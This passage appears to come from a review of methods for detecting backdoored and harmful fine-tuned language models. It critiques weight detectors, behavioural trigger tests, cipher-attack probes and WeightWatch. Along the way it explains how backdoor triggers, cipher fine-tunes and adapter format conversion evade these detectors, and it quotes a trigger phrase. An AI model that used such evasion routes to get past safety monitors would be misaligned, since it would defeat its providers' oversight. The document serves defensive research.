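An AUROC of 0 means that the detector scored every harmful adapter below every benign one. The features separate the two groups, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector learned, so reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 1. A defender would need labelled examples of the new attack to know to reverse them. Without those examples, any threshold low enough to catch one harmful adapter would also flag every benign one.

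Paul attributes the reversal to how the two kinds of adapter are made. DPO builds up an update over many small steps, which spread it across many directions. Steering writes in a single direction, so its update to each matrix is effectively rank 1. The detector learned to recognise the spread-out pattern, and the steered adapters lie on the opposite side of the healthy ones.

A linear detector could easily make this mistake. Suppose healthy updates have a stable rank of about 3 and DPO updates about 4 (invented numbers). The detector learns to score updates with a higher stable rank as more suspicious. A rank-1 update has a stable rank of exactly 1, the lowest possible value, so the detector rates it as healthier than any healthy adapter in its training data.

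It isn't certain that this happened, however, because an AUROC compares two groups and Paul doesn't clearly state which group the steered adapters were compared with. The paper describes the result as every steered adapter scoring lower than every DPO adapter. Healthy adapters scored about 0.001 and DPO adapters about 0.999. If the steered adapters had scored 0.5, they would have ranked below all the DPO adapters (an AUROC of 0) but above all the healthy ones (an AUROC of 1), and the detector would have worked. Paul does warn that such a detector would classify steered adapters as safe, which suggests that their scores were low, but they could still have been higher than the healthy adapters' scores.

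Paul also acknowledges that the steered adapters failed to produce coherent text, so the reversal may only show what a broken adapter looks like. Judged by behaviour, these adapters weren't harmful, so passing them as safe wasn't really an error. A proper test of transfer between training methods needs working adapters from the second method.

### Harm or training method?

The perfect score on healthy and DPO adapters is also hard to interpret. Paul says it was obtained within a single training method, but the healthy adapters came from supervised training and the harmful ones from DPO.

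| | Supervised training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 10 adapters | None |
| Reversed preferences | None | 14 adapters |

Because two of the four cells are empty, a detector that recognised DPO rather than harm would get the same perfect score. The importance of the direction features makes it more likely that the detector is doing this. These features measure how far an adapter points away from the average supervised adapter, and a harmless DPO adapter might well point away from it too. The missing controls are DPO adapters trained on the same pairs with the labels the right way round.

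The reversed-helpfulness adapters also suggest that the score measures something other than harmful compliance. They complied with harmful requests only slightly more often than healthy adapters, yet the detector flagged them with near certainty. Among these six adapters, the score rose with every increase in training steps, while compliance correlated only weakly with steps, and not statistically significantly. The detector may have detected the loss of helpfulness, which the harm benchmark doesn't measure, or just the amount of DPO training.

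The test set was tiny as well. Probably only about three of its 11 adapters were healthy, so it says little about false alarms.

One comparison holds the training method constant, because the reversed-harmlessness and reversed-helpfulness adapters were both trained using DPO with identical settings. The detector separated them with an AUROC of 1.00, but on only five test adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten.

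Better evidence comes from an analysis that used no labels. Paul found the direction along which the DPO adapters' full weight updates varied most. It accounted for 20.6% of the variation, separated the two kinds of adapter completely, and was almost unrelated to the number of training steps. The weights therefore appear to reflect which preference data an adapter was trained on. But the two datasets contain different prompts, so the difference may come from their subject matter rather than from what the model learned from the reversed labels.

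The detector's score also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance, across the ten healthy and 14 DPO adapters. This cleared the pass mark of 0.60, but it says less about severity than it seems to. Suppose every DPO adapter had both a higher score and a higher compliance rate than every healthy one, while the order within each group was random. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / [n(n² − 1)/6],

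where n is the number of adapters and d is the difference between an adapter's two ranks. For 24 adapters, the term in brackets is 2,300. Random order within groups of ten and 14 gives an expected Σd² of 165 + 455 = 620, so the expected correlation is 1 − 620/2,300 = 0.73. A detector that only told the two groups apart could therefore reach 0.72. Paul likewise attributes the correlation mainly to the boundary between healthy and DPO adapters.

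The remaining finding is fairly modest. On one base model, weight features separated adapters made by supervised training on normal data from adapters made by DPO on reversed preferences, and the DPO adapters were more harmful on average. Paul recommends calibrating a separate detector for each training method and using an anomaly detector for unknown methods. That seems sensible, but an adapter's files don't normally record whether its maker used DPO, so a repository would also need a way to choose which detector to apply.

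### AdaLoRA reverses two backdoor detectors

PADBench provides stronger evidence of a reversal. Its adapters include LoRA and four of its variants. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on LoRA adapters and tested it on the variants. Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on all but one of the adapter types and tested it on the one left out.

| Test adapters | PEFTGuard accuracy | PEFTGuard AUROC | Z-PEFT AUROC |
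|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Training type | Training type | 0.996 |
| QLoRA | 100% | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| LoRA+ | 99% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DoRA | 99% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AdaLoRA | 50% | 0.000 | 0.263 |

The good results involve three close variants of LoRA, all of which learn a product BA of fixed rank. QLoRA trains an ordinary LoRA adapter on a compressed copy of the base model. LoRA+ uses a higher learning rate for B than for A. DoRA splits each weight matrix into a size and a direction and applies BA to the direction.

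AdaLoRA instead writes the update as PΛQ, where the diagonal matrix Λ holds the singular values. It can drop the less important ones during training, so some matrices end up with a higher rank than others. Both research groups suggest that this changes the traces a backdoor leaves, but neither tested this. One test would be to train AdaLoRA adapters without dropping any singular values and see whether the reversal disappears.

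The low rank of the AdaLoRA adapters is probably not the cause, since the LoRA+ adapters also have rank 8 and both detectors handled those almost perfectly.

This reversal is more convincing than Paul's because the test compares backdoored AdaLoRA adapters with benign AdaLoRA adapters, so a detector can't tell them apart by adapter type. PEFTGuard's AUROC was 0.000 in all three training runs. The two detectors also use quite different features, which suggests that the cause lies in the adapters rather than in one detector.

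The adapter variants carry the Hard attack, which both detectors had trained on in other types of adapter. When the training set included AdaLoRA, both detectors had an AUROC of 1.000 on it, so backdoors in AdaLoRA adapters are not hard to detect in general. A defender can therefore fix the failure on AdaLoRA by adding such adapters to the training set, but that doesn't help with other unfamiliar adapter types.

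A detector can refuse to score unfamiliar adapter types, since an adapter's configuration file normally gives its type, but an attacker can get around this by converting the adapter. Setting B = PΛ and A = Q turns an AdaLoRA adapter into an ordinary LoRA file with the same update. The weights would still have whatever pattern AdaLoRA gave them, even though the file would be labeled LoRA.

### Transfer between ranks

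Changing the rank reduced these two detectors' performance much less. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on rank-256 adapters and tested it on eight other ranks from 8 to 2,048. Its AUROC was at least 0.995 and its accuracy at least 96% at every rank, so both its ordering of adapters and its classification threshold carried over. When Pitzalis and colleagues left one rank at a time out of training, Z-PEFT's AUROC on the omitted rank was at least 0.98 for every rank up to 1,024 and 0.96 for rank 2,048. The largest rank is a harder test because the detector has to extrapolate beyond the ranks it was trained on.

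Both experiments used only the Hard attack, so they show that a detector can recognise a known backdoor at a new rank, but not whether it would do so if the backdoor were also new.

A simpler weight statistic still scored backdoored adapters above clean ones when the adapter rank changed, but its original threshold no longer separated them reliably. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* measures the size of the update to each matrix, adjusts it for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation across the adapter's matrices. The study set the threshold at 10.52 × 10⁻⁵, the highest value among four clean rank-16 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, then applied it to adapters of other ranks for the same base model.

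| Rank | Clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | Poisoned adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | Clean flagged | Poisoned flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The AUROC is 1.000 in every row, but the threshold misses every backdoor at rank 8 and flags every clean adapter at rank 32 because the statistic increases with rank. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's configuration and use a separate threshold for each rank, which requires clean adapters of every rank but no new attacks.

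### Why most weight detectors serve one base model

A detector built for one base model may not accept inputs from another. Z-PEFT's 49,152 features are specific to the layers and heads of Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers with 40 heads each, so the same procedure gives 76,800 features, which a logistic regression with 49,152 coefficients can't use. PEFTGuard has the same problem with its input, a block of raw weights.

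Even if two base models have weight matrices of the same shape, a detector built on one may not work on the other. Separately trained models can arrange their internal features differently, so head 5 of layer 10 may do different jobs in the two models. The typical size of an update can also differ. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B both have 28 layers, and adapters for both change 196 matrices. But the weight statistic in the LoRA backdoor study averages 10.4 × 10⁻⁵ for clean adapters on the smaller model and 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for those on the larger one. The threshold from the smaller model would flag none of the larger model's adapters, clean or poisoned.

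For these reasons, researchers usually train a new detector for each base model. Sun and colleagues report accuracies of 98.3% to 100% for PEFTGuard on seven base models, and Pitzalis and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.991 to 1.000 for Z-PEFT on five. Both groups trained each detector on adapters for the same base model they tested it on. These results show that both methods of building a detector work on several architectures, but not that a finished detector transfers from one to another. A repository that relied on either method would need a collection of backdoored adapters for every base model it hosts.

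Sun and colleagues also tried shrinking the updates from different models to a common size, so that one classifier could take them all as input. They say that detection remained strong but give no figures, and they say that transfer to unknown models still needs study.

### A behavioural detector that moved between models

Behavioural detectors avoid the problem of shape because they use a model's answers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested one on three base models. The paper's backdoored classifiers miss injection attempts that contain the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard.

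The detector adds each prefix on a list to 60 known injection attempts and records the share that the adapter classifies as harmless. The main score is the highest share minus the average share, so an adapter scores high if one prefix produces a much higher share than the others. The average share is a second score. The list leaves out the real trigger but includes five other references to internet standards.

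The study set a threshold of 0.025 on the main score using four clean adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, then applied it unchanged to two other models. The table compares the results with the AUROC of the weight statistic.

| Base model | Clean adapters passed | Poisoned adapters flagged | Weight statistic AUROC | Adapters behind the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (calibration) | 4 of 4 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 4 clean, 30 poisoned |
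| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 of 1 | 6 of 6 | 0.645 | 4 clean, 19 poisoned |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.556 | 3 clean, 3 poisoned |

On the two new models, the lowest score for a poisoned adapter was 0.168, more than six times the threshold. The threshold probably carried over because the score is a share of wrong answers, which means the same thing on any model.

The comparison somewhat favours the behavioural test. On the 7B model, that test used six poisoned adapters from a single seed, and the backdoor worked at least 58% of the time in each. The 19 adapters in the weight test included some in which the backdoor hardly worked. Weak attacks don't explain the weight statistic's failure, though. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 96% of the time on average, yet the statistic's mean was the same as for clean adapters.

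Choosing a different weight statistic for each model helped in only one case. None of the 19 statistics had an AUROC above 0.70 on the 7B model. Four reached 1.000 on the Llama model, but that test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With so few adapters, a useless statistic would score all the poisoned ones above all the clean ones one time in 20, so we should expect about one of the 19 to do so by chance. Related statistics also tend to succeed together, so four successes are weak evidence.

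The evidence on the behavioural detector's false alarms is even more limited, since it comes from two clean adapters. The threshold of 0.025 is also so low that a clean adapter can reach it by misjudging two of the 60 injection attempts under one prefix. Its highest share would then be 0.033, which can still reach the threshold after subtracting the average. In a later experiment with a longer list of prefixes, a new clean adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the model the threshold was set for, scored 0.031, which would have triggered a false alarm.

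The backdoor's trigger also differed between models, which could have defeated the detector. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the adapters responded to almost any prefix that mentioned an RFC. On Llama, the same training data produced adapters that responded to prefixes beginning with "per", even the nonsense prefix "perfunctory effervescent loquacity". In the two Llama adapters where the backdoor worked reliably, these prefixes triggered it 84% to 90% of the time, and other prefixes 6% to 10%. The detector caught these adapters because its list happened to include several prefixes beginning with "per", although its designers had chosen the list with references to standards in mind.

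A different trigger exposed this dependence on the list. The study trained three more poisoned adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which worked 67% to 90% of the time. With no similar prefix in the list, their main scores were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean adapter scored 0.029. The second score clearly flagged two of the three. The main score therefore failed on the original base model when the trigger was new, although the detector had transferred to two new base models with a familiar trigger.

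## Activation probes tested on unseen ciphers

The behavioural detector failed when its list of prefixes contained nothing like the attacker's trigger. Guessing a cipher is harder because there are so many possible keys. But a provider that hosts the fine-tune can instead wait for the attacker to send an encoded request and examine the model's activations as it processes the request. In the main test of this idea, a linear probe caught between 96.8% and 99.5% of harmful requests written in ciphers absent from its training data. The test doesn't show whether the probe detected the harm or only the encoding.

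### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens and computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token at each layer. The last token's hidden state is a natural one to use, because by then the model has read the whole request. A linear probe turns it into a probability that the request is harmful:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of fitted weights and b is a constant. Suppose h = (1.5, 0.5, 3), w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1. Then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, and p is 0.82. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers.

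All fine-tunes of one base model have hidden states of the same length. A developer can therefore run requests through several fine-tunes, fit one probe to the pooled hidden states, and apply it to a fine-tune it was not fitted on. Pooling should favour probe weights that work in every fine-tune over weights that depend on a quirk of one.

A probe fitted on a base model works on a fine-tuned version only if fine-tuning leaves the relevant directions roughly where they were. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. Between base model and successor, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the AUROC on XSTest, a set of prompts in which even the safe ones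 contain alarming words, changed by no more than 0.027. However, these successors came from ordinary developers, and every prompt was in plain text.

### What CIFR contains

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduces the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR). Its base model is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, because smaller models such as the 8B version reason too poorly in cipher for the attack to work.

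Every attack has the usual two phases. The first teaches the cipher using 20,000 harmless examples. For all the attacks, the harmful training requests come from one collection and the test requests from another, AdvBench.

| Cipher | How it hides the message | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII | Each character becomes its numeric code | Training and testing |
| Walnut50, Walnut51 | A scrambled alphabet replaces the normal one | Training and testing |
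| StartSpeak | Each line of a poem starts with a word of the message | Training and testing |
| Walnut52 | The same as Walnut50, with a different scrambled alphabet | Testing only |
| EndSpeak | Each line of a poem ends with a word of the message | Testing only |
| Keyed Polybius | Each letter becomes its position in a scrambled grid | Testing only |

CIFR also has six benign fine-tunes, which cover general instructions, protein science and distillation (training on a stronger model's answers). It has another 57 small distillations, each on a separate exam subject. The probe was trained on four benign fine-tunes and the four training ciphers. Its benign tests included three other fine-tunes, for long protein tasks, general chat and exam questions.

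CIFR uses the hidden state at layer 32 because that layer scored marginally higher than any other. Nearby layers gave similar results, so this choice probably didn't inflate the scores much.

### Results for each cipher

The probe was compared with three other monitors. The first is self-reflection, in which the fine-tuned model judges whether a request is harmful. The second is a Claude model that the attacker has not fine-tuned, and the third is OpenAI's moderation filter. The table gives the share of harmful encoded requests that each one caught.

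| Cipher | In probe's training | Probe | Self-reflection | Claude monitor | Moderation filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | Yes | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Walnut50 | Yes | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Walnut51 | Yes | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 0% |
| StartSpeak | Yes | 100% | 87.4% | 45.8% | 0% |
| Walnut52 | No | 96.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
| EndSpeak | No | 99.3% | 88.5% | 80.7% | 0.2% |
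| Keyed Polybius | No | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |

The paper reports a headline detection accuracy of over 99%. Accuracy averages 99.4% over all seven ciphers, but four of them were in the training set. Over the three unseen ciphers it averages 98.5%, which is still high. Oddly, the probe did worst on Walnut52, which differs from two of the training ciphers only in its key.

On Walnut52 and Keyed Polybius, both prompted monitors did slightly better than the probe. The probe's advantage comes entirely from the two poetry ciphers, and the probe had been trained on StartSpeak, which is very similar to EndSpeak. The designers argue that the comparison favours the prompted monitors, because their instructions warn about encoded messages and include examples. But the encoded examples are words broken up by symbols, which would help with encoded text that looks like gibberish but hardly at all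 with poems.

The unseen ciphers are also fairly similar to the training ciphers. Walnut52 is a new key, and EndSpeak is a small variation. CIFR counts Keyed Polybius as a new cipher family, but Keyed Polybius replaces each letter with a fixed code, as ASCII does. If mechanism defines an attack family, all seven ciphers belong to the same one. Training the probes only on the letter ciphers and testing them on the poems would be a harder test.

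The probe's false alarm rate is less clear. Its accuracy on the benign fine-tunes was between 99.6% and 100%, but CIFR tests these models on both harmless prompts and plain harmful requests, so the accuracy may combine results from both. The paper plots false positive rates without tabulating them and describes them as "low to moderate".

### Harm or encoding?

A probe could get these results without using the meaning of any encoded request. By design, CIFR leaves harmless use of the cipher fine-tunes undefined, and its training algorithm takes harmful prompts from cipher fine-tunes and harmless prompts from benign ones. The tests therefore include no harmless prompts to cipher fine-tunes.

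| | Plain text | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Benign fine-tunes | Not tested |
| Harmful request | Benign fine-tunes | Cipher fine-tunes |

A probe that flagged all encoded text would score 100% on every cipher. The Claude monitor may have done something similar. It was instructed to look for encoded content and to mark anything doubtful as unsafe, and it caught every request in all five of the letter ciphers. It may have deciphered some of the requests, but it could have caught them all without doing so.

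Encoding is also easy for a probe to learn. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a probe built to detect encoding itself had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on encodings left out of its training. It flagged none of the 1,489 responses from tests with ordinary text, some of which used openly harmful prompts. So a probe can generalise to unseen ciphers, which looks like the most impressive part of the CIFR result, without detecting harm.

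Plain-text probes have failed the equivalent control. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted classifiers to models' hidden states, then swapped the harmful content of the test prompts for harmless content but kept the grammar. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On AdvBench, the source of CIFR's test requests, the classifiers still flagged 71% to 79% of the harmless versions. When the team rephrased these versions, the classifiers classified most of them as harmless, so the classifiers had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased.

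There is also some evidence that probes can work on ciphers they were not trained on. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied an existing harmful-intent probe, without retraining it, to requests in five letter-based ciphers. Detection improved sharply once the model had learned each cipher through fine-tuning, with the AUROC reaching 0.989. This suggests that a model that can read a cipher represents encoded requests much as it represents plain ones. The evidence would be strong if the harmless requests in the comparison were also encoded. In CIFR, however, probes trained only on plain text did poorly on unseen ciphers, and adding a single cipher family to the training set improved them greatly. They may have learned to find harm in encoded text, or only to recognize encoded text.

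CIFR's designers also fitted a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts, removed the direction it used, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 or so probes worked almost perfectly. The designers conclude that harm occupies a whole subspace of the activations. But encoded and plain text differ in many ways, so probes that were detecting encoding could easily produce the same result.

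To test whether the directions affect the model's behavior, the researchers pushed its activations along some of them and found that a strong push could make the model answer a question about hacking. Along the first direction, however, a strong push either way had this effect, which looks more like a general disruption of refusals than a scale from harmless to harmful. Repeating the experiment with random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

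The missing control would be easy to add, because the first phase of each attack already uses harmless instructions in the cipher. A tester could leave some of these out of training and send them to the finished fine-tune. For EndSpeak, the tester would also need to send ordinary poems with short lines, since a probe might be flagging verse.

### Probes after plain-text attacks

The encoding problem doesn't arise when all the requests are in plain text. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six safety-trained models on five to 100 harmful examples. After 100 examples, the models refused at most 6% of harmful requests, compared with over 90% before fine-tuning.

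The researchers fitted probes to each original model at four depths, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, then applied them unchanged to the same prompts in the attacked models. With three training runs per model, this gave 72 results for the 100-example attack. The AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, and in 67 cases it was higher than that of a classifier that only counted words, which scored about 0.84.

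Fitting and testing the probes on the same prompts inflates these figures. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with new prompts, the probes got AUROCs of 0.824 to 0.942, against 0.813 for word counting. The probes still tended to rank harmful requests above harmless ones, but the lowest score was only slightly better than that of word counting.

The original thresholds mostly failed. In 49 of the 72 cases, accuracy was 60% or lower, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy tended to be lower when the scores had moved further between the original and attacked models (a rank correlation of −0.80). On a test set that was one-third harmless, some probes had an accuracy of about 33%, the same as if they had flagged nothing.

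A defender can partly correct this without any harmful examples. The researchers ran 100 harmless prompts through each attacked model and reset the threshold so that 5% of them would trigger an alarm. Accuracy on the remaining prompts varied widely. It was 96% to 97% at the shallowest depth in OLMo-2-7B, but 45% to 73% at one depth in Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama, resetting the threshold helped in eight cases and hurt in four.

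With new prompts on Llama, resetting the threshold raised balanced accuracy from 60.2% to 71.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless prompts passed. After the reset, the false positive rate was between 4% and 9%. These figures imply that the probes caught only about half of the harmful requests on average. On a benign adapter tested as a control, resetting the threshold lowered balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 points.

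Scores can shift in a similar way when a developer trains a model against a fixed probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the scores of harmful and harmless answers both fell until the average harmful answer scored below the threshold, although the two groups remained separable. That training was designed to change how the probe classified answers, whereas Lee and colleagues' attacks shifted the scores without being designed to.

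A threshold can also fail when only the prompts change. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but with it the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another collection. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign.

CIFR's probe seems to have avoided this problem, since it caught at least 96.8% of the requests in each unseen cipher. This may be because it was trained on eight fine-tunes, whereas Lee and colleagues fitted each probe to a single unmodified model. Or it may be because encoded text lies so far from plain text that moderate shifts make no difference. A probe trained on several plain-text attacks and tested on a new one would help show which explanation is right.

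The attacks by Lee and colleagues all use ordinary supervised training on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, which also supplies the prompts for their probes. The study therefore shows how well a probe works on new fine-tunes made by one method, but not whether its ranking holds for attacks that use a backdoor, a cipher or preference training.

### From flagged requests to a harmful fine-tune

All these probes classify requests, not fine-tunes. A probe can flag a request for bomb-making instructions whether the model is about to refuse or answer. Lee and colleagues found that three base models with no safety training separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions, with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 compared with 0.946 to 0.976. So the probes mostly detect something that models learn in pre-training, and ranking requests well gives little evidence of whether a fine-tune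 is harmful.

Small error rates add up when a provider combines the results for many requests. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless requests, independently of each other. If one flag is enough to classify a fine-tune as harmful, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of a false alarm. Requiring ten flags per 1,000 requests cuts this to about 1%. If the probe detects 96.8% of harmful encoded requests, this threshold would still normally catch an attacker who hides 20 of them among 980 harmless ones. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because one customer's requests tend to resemble each other, so a provider would need to measure false alarms per fine-tune.

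By that count, CIFR's evidence on unseen ciphers comes from only three harmful fine-tunes. The method also works only once the attacker has started using the cipher. Repositories don't have access to that traffic, and a provider that wants to judge a fine-tune before release needs another approach, such as introspection adapters, which make a fine-tune describe what it has learned.

The shift in a probe's scores might help identify harmful fine-tunes. A defender could run a fixed set of harmless prompts through the base model and the fine-tune and measure how far the scores move. This would require no triggers or ciphers, but ordinary fine-tuning may also move the scores, and one benign adapter is not enough to tell whether it does.

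Lee and colleagues did test one detector that judges the whole fine-tune, for a slightly different purpose. They had found that removing the two largest singular directions from a harmful update often restored refusals, and they wanted a warning of when this repair would fail. Their score measures how evenly an update's strength is spread over its directions:

score = (Σσᵢ²)² / (r Σσᵢ⁴),

where r is the adapter's rank. For the two invented updates used earlier to illustrate spectral statistics, the spread-out one (4, 3, 2, 1) scores 0.64 and the concentrated one (7, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.28. The detector flags high scores. Its threshold of 0.546 came from 75 benign Llama adapters, three of which it flagged.

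Of 26 successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 resisted the repair, and the detector flagged only three of those. All three came from an attacker who deliberately spread out the update. The detector missed ten ordinary harmful fine-tunes and one from an attacker who repeatedly removed the two largest directions during training. These 11 scored between 0.30 and 0.37, well within the benign range.

The detector would probably do no better as a general test for harm. When the researchers varied the length of training, average scores for ordinary attacks were roughly 0.29 to 0.39, far below the threshold. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because all 75 benign adapters were trained on parts of one instruction dataset, Alpaca.

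## Detectors fitted without harmful examples

Lee and colleagues set that detector's threshold using only benign adapters. Other researchers build entire detectors from only benign fine-tunes or ordinary requests. These detectors can't overfit to known attacks, but they may flag harmless fine-tunes that differ from the benign examples used to build them.

### Defining what is normal

In an invented example, a detector measures only the size of each weight update. Five benign customer-service fine-tunes have update sizes of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.16. The detector flags any update more than three standard deviations above the mean, so its threshold is about 1.67.

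| New fine-tune | Size | Standard deviations from the mean | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, customer service | 1.3 | +0.6 | No |
| Cipher attack | 1.8 | +3.8 | Yes |
| Backdoor with a small update | 1.1 | −0.6 | No |
| Benign, protein science | 2.1 | +5.7 | Yes |

The detector catches the cipher attack, although it was fitted without cipher examples. It misses the backdoor, whose update looks ordinary, as do the updates from the 11 attacks that Lee and colleagues' detector missed. It also flags the protein fine-tune, which is harmless but unlike anything in the reference set.

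The developer could add protein fine-tunes to the reference set. The threshold would then have to rise above 2.1, so the cipher attack, at 1.8, would pass. With this one measurement, no threshold can flag the cipher attack without also flagging the protein job. A second measurement might separate them, but the developer would have to find one without knowing what the next attack looks like.

Known attacks can also still influence such a detector through the developer's choice of measurement, layer or cut-off.

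### Watching the directions that fine-tuning changed

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) presents WeightWatch. Like the cipher probes, it evaluates individual requests to a fine-tune, so it is mainly useful to whoever hosts the model. It starts from ΔW, the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix. For an input vector a, this changes the matrix's output by ΔW·a. The left singular vectors of ΔW are the directions in which the output can shift, ordered from strongest to weakest. If a backdoor uses one of these directions, activations should rarely align with it until the trigger appears.

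1. In each layer, WeightWatch computes ΔW for the two matrices that write to the hidden state and takes the top 20 left singular vectors of each.
2. It runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tune. For each direction, it records the highest and lowest cosine similarity (a measure of alignment from −1 to 1) with the hidden state of any token.
3. It flags a new request if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widens the range to include it.

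If n − 1 conversations have set the ranges for t directions and the next conversation comes from the same source, the probability of a false positive is at most 2t/n. For any one direction, each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one falls above the range with probability 1/n. It falls below the range with the same probability. Adding these probabilities over all t directions gives the bound.

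For Llama-2-7B, WeightWatch monitors 40 directions in each of 29 layers, or 1,160 in total. With ranges set from about 45,000 conversations, the bound is 5.2%. Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, which doubles the bound to 10.3%. For the backdoored models, the rates they measured on new conversations from the same source were all below 1%, presumably because an odd conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once. The bound holds only while new conversations resemble the old ones, so it gives no guarantee if a customer's users start asking for something different.

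### How well WeightWatch catches backdoors

Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoors that make Llama-2-7B comply with harmful requests. The table shows the share of triggered requests that WeightWatch had flagged by the end of the model's answer.

| Trigger | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Poisoned reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or string | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Several words, all required | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
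| Any one of several words | 66.7% | 93.3% | Not tested |
| "Current year: 2024" | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |

The workshop abstract of *Watch the Weights* reports that the method stops up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate below 1.2%. The current version lowers that bound to 1% and claims a detection rate of 93% to 100% across all nine set-ups, but its results include a detection rate of 66.7%.

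Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that low figure to the trigger words. Two of the three, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations, so the ranges the detector had recorded as normal probably already covered them. But when they retrained the adapter with three rare trigger words, the share rose only to 69.7%, so common words can't be the whole explanation. The retrained adapter was somewhat incoherent, which may also have lowered the result.

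Coherence also mattered in another test. The first fully fine-tuned models were trained on poor data and gave incoherent answers. WeightWatch flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of their triggered requests for the three types of trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan then rebuilt the data and retrained the models, which produced the much better figures in the table. Replacing the broken models was reasonable, but the original results suggest that the method works less well on carelessly made attacks.

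The full fine-tuning results are averaged over 45 saved models, but these come from only nine training runs, each saved five times. With the five LoRA adapters and five reinforcement-learning models, the table covers 19 runs. All the models have backdoors, so the results don't test detection of identity-shifting or cipher attacks.

WeightWatch also needs the original base model. Zhong and Raghunathan tested a version that took the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights. On the five reinforcement-learning models, it flagged 100%, 100%, 45%, 43% and 7% of triggered requests, at a false positive rate of about 10%. On the last model, it did slightly worse than flagging requests at random. Fine-tuned weights mostly contain what the model learned before fine-tuning, so their strongest directions may have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.

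### Unusual requests to harmless fine-tunes

WeightWatch does not distinguish a harmful new behaviour from a harmless one. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested it on three models that had undergone unlearning, which is training to remove some knowledge or ability. WeightWatch flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter to a model trained to forget him, 95% of relevant questions to a model trained not to produce harmful content, and 36% of relevant questions to a model trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security.

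These detections are successes for checking what a fine-tune has unlearned, but false alarms for detecting harmful fine-tunes, since none of the three models is an attack. Zhong and Raghunathan had removed the unlearned topics from the conversations before setting the ranges. An honest customer would face the same situation if their fine-tune had a special skill that the provider's reference conversations never used. The provider could set the ranges on the customer's own requests, but an attacker who sent triggered requests while the ranges were being set would cause WeightWatch to accept them.

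The false positive tests included some unfamiliar prompts. WeightWatch flagged an average of at most 0.4% of exam questions in each set-up, and up to 1.3% of requests from another chat collection for individual models. But these prompts were given to backdoored models. Nobody measured how often WeightWatch would flag normal use of a benign fine-tune, such as one for coding.

Zhong and Raghunathan chose the number of directions by experiment and kept separate ranges for user and model tokens because this helped. They did not reserve any attacks for a final test after making these choices. The effect is probably modest, because the ranges come only from ordinary conversations.

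An auditor can also use WeightWatch to examine a fine-tune before release, by running a large collection of conversations through the model and reading those with the most extreme values. On three commonly used chat models, this revealed training on emoji, mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. This method would find a backdoor only if the collection happened to contain the trigger.

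### CANARY and the size of the hidden change

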